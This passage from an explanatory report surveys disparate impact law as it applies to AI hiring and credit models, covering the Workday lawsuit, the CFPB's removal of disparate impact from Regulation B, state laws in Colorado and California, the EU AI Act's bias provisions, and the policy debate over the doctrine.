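- report to the attorney general once it has reviewed its compliance and fixed any problems, and then annually for three years

These records would let a later reviewer calculate most of the measures in a fairness review. But the settlement doesn't set a threshold for an unacceptable disparity or say how much accuracy Earnest must give up to reduce one. Earnest could therefore test every year, find a gap and have the same argument that Upstart had with its monitor, though the attorney general would see the results and could go to court.

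### Mobley v. Workday

The hiring case to watch is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software without success. He alleges that Workday's AI tools screened out applicants because of age, race and disability. According to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, he relied on Title VII and the federal laws against age and disability discrimination. Workday denies discriminating.

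The court first had to decide whether Mobley could sue Workday, since Workday isn't the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that he could, on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by handing it part of their hiring. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims go ahead.

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over whom employers had rejected through Workday's platform, so that they could join the age claim. Workday argued that employers differ in how they use its recommendations. Lin answered that evidence common to all the applicants could settle the central question of whether the system has a disparate impact on older applicants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The ruling was preliminary and based on Mobley's allegations,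 and Workday can challenge the grouping once both sides have exchanged evidence.

Workday then argued that the disparate impact part of the age discrimination law protects employees but not job applicants. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have read it that way, HR Dive notes, but Judge Lin disagreed in 2026. In June, Lin also let claims under California's employment discrimination law continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on applicants (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). A higher court could still reverse that ruling later.

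None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools reject older applicants more often, or whether any gap is justified. Workday also has an easier defence against the age claim than it would against a race claim, because a company can justify an age disparity that rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

The evidence may be hard to interpret, because results pooled across employers can hide large gaps at particular jobs, as they did in the pymetrics records. If the same is true of Workday's tools, the company could be cleared on the basis of an overall figure even though older applicants fared badly at some employers. But vendors already have reason to keep good records and test their tools, because they can no longer assume that only their customers will be sued.

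### The federal retreat

Upstart's monitor had asked regulators to explain how lenders should choose between a model and a fairer alternative. In April 2025 President Trump instead issued Executive Order 14281, which tells agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations to the extent that they include disparate impact liability (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement*, 2026).

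The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went furthest by removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and had recognised disparate impact since 1977. The final rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, also added a statement that the Act doesn't allow such claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). By then it had already told Congress that its examiners no longer used disparate impact and were looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026)). Statistical models rarely produce such evidence unless someone has included race or an obvious stand-in as an input.

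The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, August 2026).

EEOC managers told staff in September 2025 to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. The workers could still sue, but without the agency's investigators. In October 2026 the commission voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It had also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

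### Why the law still matters to reviewers

A president can tell agencies which cases to bring but can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so a rejected applicant can still file a charge with the EEOC and, once the agency gives permission, sue the employer. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, still allows disparate impact claims under a 2015 Supreme Court decision.

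Credit cards are more exposed to the change. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists them, along with car and personal loans, among the products the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover. If the bank's compliance team flagged its credit-card model today, no CFPB examiner would ask what the bank had done about the 15-point gap.

The bank could still face claims under state law, and the federal position may change again. Four organisations, including BLDS, which had worked on the Upstart monitorship, sued the CFPB over the new rule in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The site expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the Court may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and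 a Massachusetts group filed a second lawsuit in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives some protection to a bank that stops testing now, even if a court later strikes down the CFPB's rule, because the Act covers lenders who followed an official rule in good faith. This protection doesn't extend to state law or disparate treatment claims, so the bank still has to check its inputs for close proxies of protected traits.

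The bigger change is who can discover a disparity, since rejected applicants can't inspect a bank's records as federal examiners could. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicts that more state and private cases will follow the federal withdrawal. That seems likely for hiring tools that thousands of people have used, but less likely for a lender whose applicants don't know how others fared.

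### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in 2024. It would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination and to assess each system's impact every year. The legislature postponed the law and then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments and mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and give them a way to challenge the result.

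This is a large loss for fairness reviewers. An impact assessment requires a company to examine its results for whole groups, while a notice helps one person dispute one decision, which rarely reveals a gap between groups. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

California took a different approach to hiring. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have stated that an employer can break the state's discrimination law by using an automated system that disadvantages a protected group. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. They don't have to test it for bias, but a court can consider whether they did, how good and recent the tests were, and how they responded to the results. An employer may therefore be in a worse position if it ignores a gap it finds than if it fixes it, and one that never tested can't cite testing in its defence.

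Separate California privacy rules apply from January 2027 to larger businesses that let software make hiring decisions with little human involvement. These businesses must tell applicants before using the software and explain on request how it reached its result. New York City still requires audits but enforces the requirement weakly, which the state comptroller has criticised.

### The European Union

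The EU's AI Act treats most AI systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The developer of such a system must examine its training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The developer must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and are aware that they may rely on it too much.

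An employer or bank that uses the system has fewer duties. It must assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Banks must also assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before using the system to judge creditworthiness.

The Act has no equivalent of the impact ratio and sets no maximum gap. A developer could examine its training data carefully and still sell a model that selects groups at very different rates, as pymetrics did when job applicants differed from its reference sample. Whether the result was lawful would then depend on the older European laws on indirect discrimination.

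European reviewers have had particular trouble getting data on race, because EU privacy law generally forbids companies to process information about ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. A developer can use this information only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, wouldn't be enough. It must restrict access to the data, share them with nobody, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. Sex and age aren't restricted this way, so companies can already test for disparities between those groups under ordinary privacy rules.

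The exception removes only the legal obstacle. A company that never asked applicants about their ethnic origin still lacks that data, and Europe has no standard method like BISG for estimating it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, reviewers at European employers therefore work mainly under discrimination and privacy law.

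### The dispute over disparate impact liability

Opponents of disparate impact liability say that it causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. Groups differ in education, experience and credit history for many reasons, so almost any standard will produce a gap between them. An employer sued over the gap has to prove that its standard is necessary, which is slow, expensive and uncertain. It is safer to avoid the gap by choosing people partly by race. On this view, the law pushes firms towards quotas without requiring them, and individuals lose jobs or loans because of their group. This argument appears in Executive Order 14281 and in the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026.

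In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because few Black candidates scored high enough and it feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled for the mostly white firefighters who had passed, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the disparate impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales." The Court held that an employer could not discard results on racial grounds without strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

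The CFPB also argues, more narrowly, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, contains no language that allows claims based on effects (Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*). Its opponents answer that the 1977 regulation cited evidence from the Act's history that Congress intended an effects test, and that courts and regulators accepted this for about 50 years (NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*).

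Supporters say that the doctrine removes arbitrary barriers and leaves justified standards alone. Burrows says the test for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires, and stresses that the doctrine protects qualified workers of every background. Supporters also think AI makes the doctrine more necessary, because a model can reject qualified people for reasons its owner can't explain, and a law that prohibits only intentional discrimination would miss this.

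They add that the law already forbids quotas in hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in housing in 2015, the Court shared the worry about quotas and told lower courts to reject claims based on a statistical gap alone.

Upstart's case is some evidence against the strong form of the quota argument, because neither side behaved as though the numbers had to match. The company knew for years that its approval rates for Black applicants were below the monitor's threshold, and it kept the more accurate model. The monitor declined to recommend Model 4, the only one of the two that would have brought every group up to 0.90. But Upstart had agreed to the review and faced no lawsuit over the gap. An employer with a weaker defence and a smaller legal budget might well decide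 that adjusting its hiring would cost less than defending a lawsuit.

The opponents' objection also applies when reviewers search for alternative models. A bank that trains 1,000 models and picks one because it approves more Black applicants has taken race into account, even if race is not an input to the model. Supporters reply that no applicant has a right to the first model the bank built, and that the bank applies the chosen model to everyone in the same way. *Ricci* leaves room for this, because the Court said that employers may consider how to design a fair test before they give it. It objected to New Haven changing the rules after people had taken the exam. Searching for alternatives before launch is therefore legally safer than correcting decisions already made, but courts have not settled whether choosing a model by its racial results is disparate treatment.
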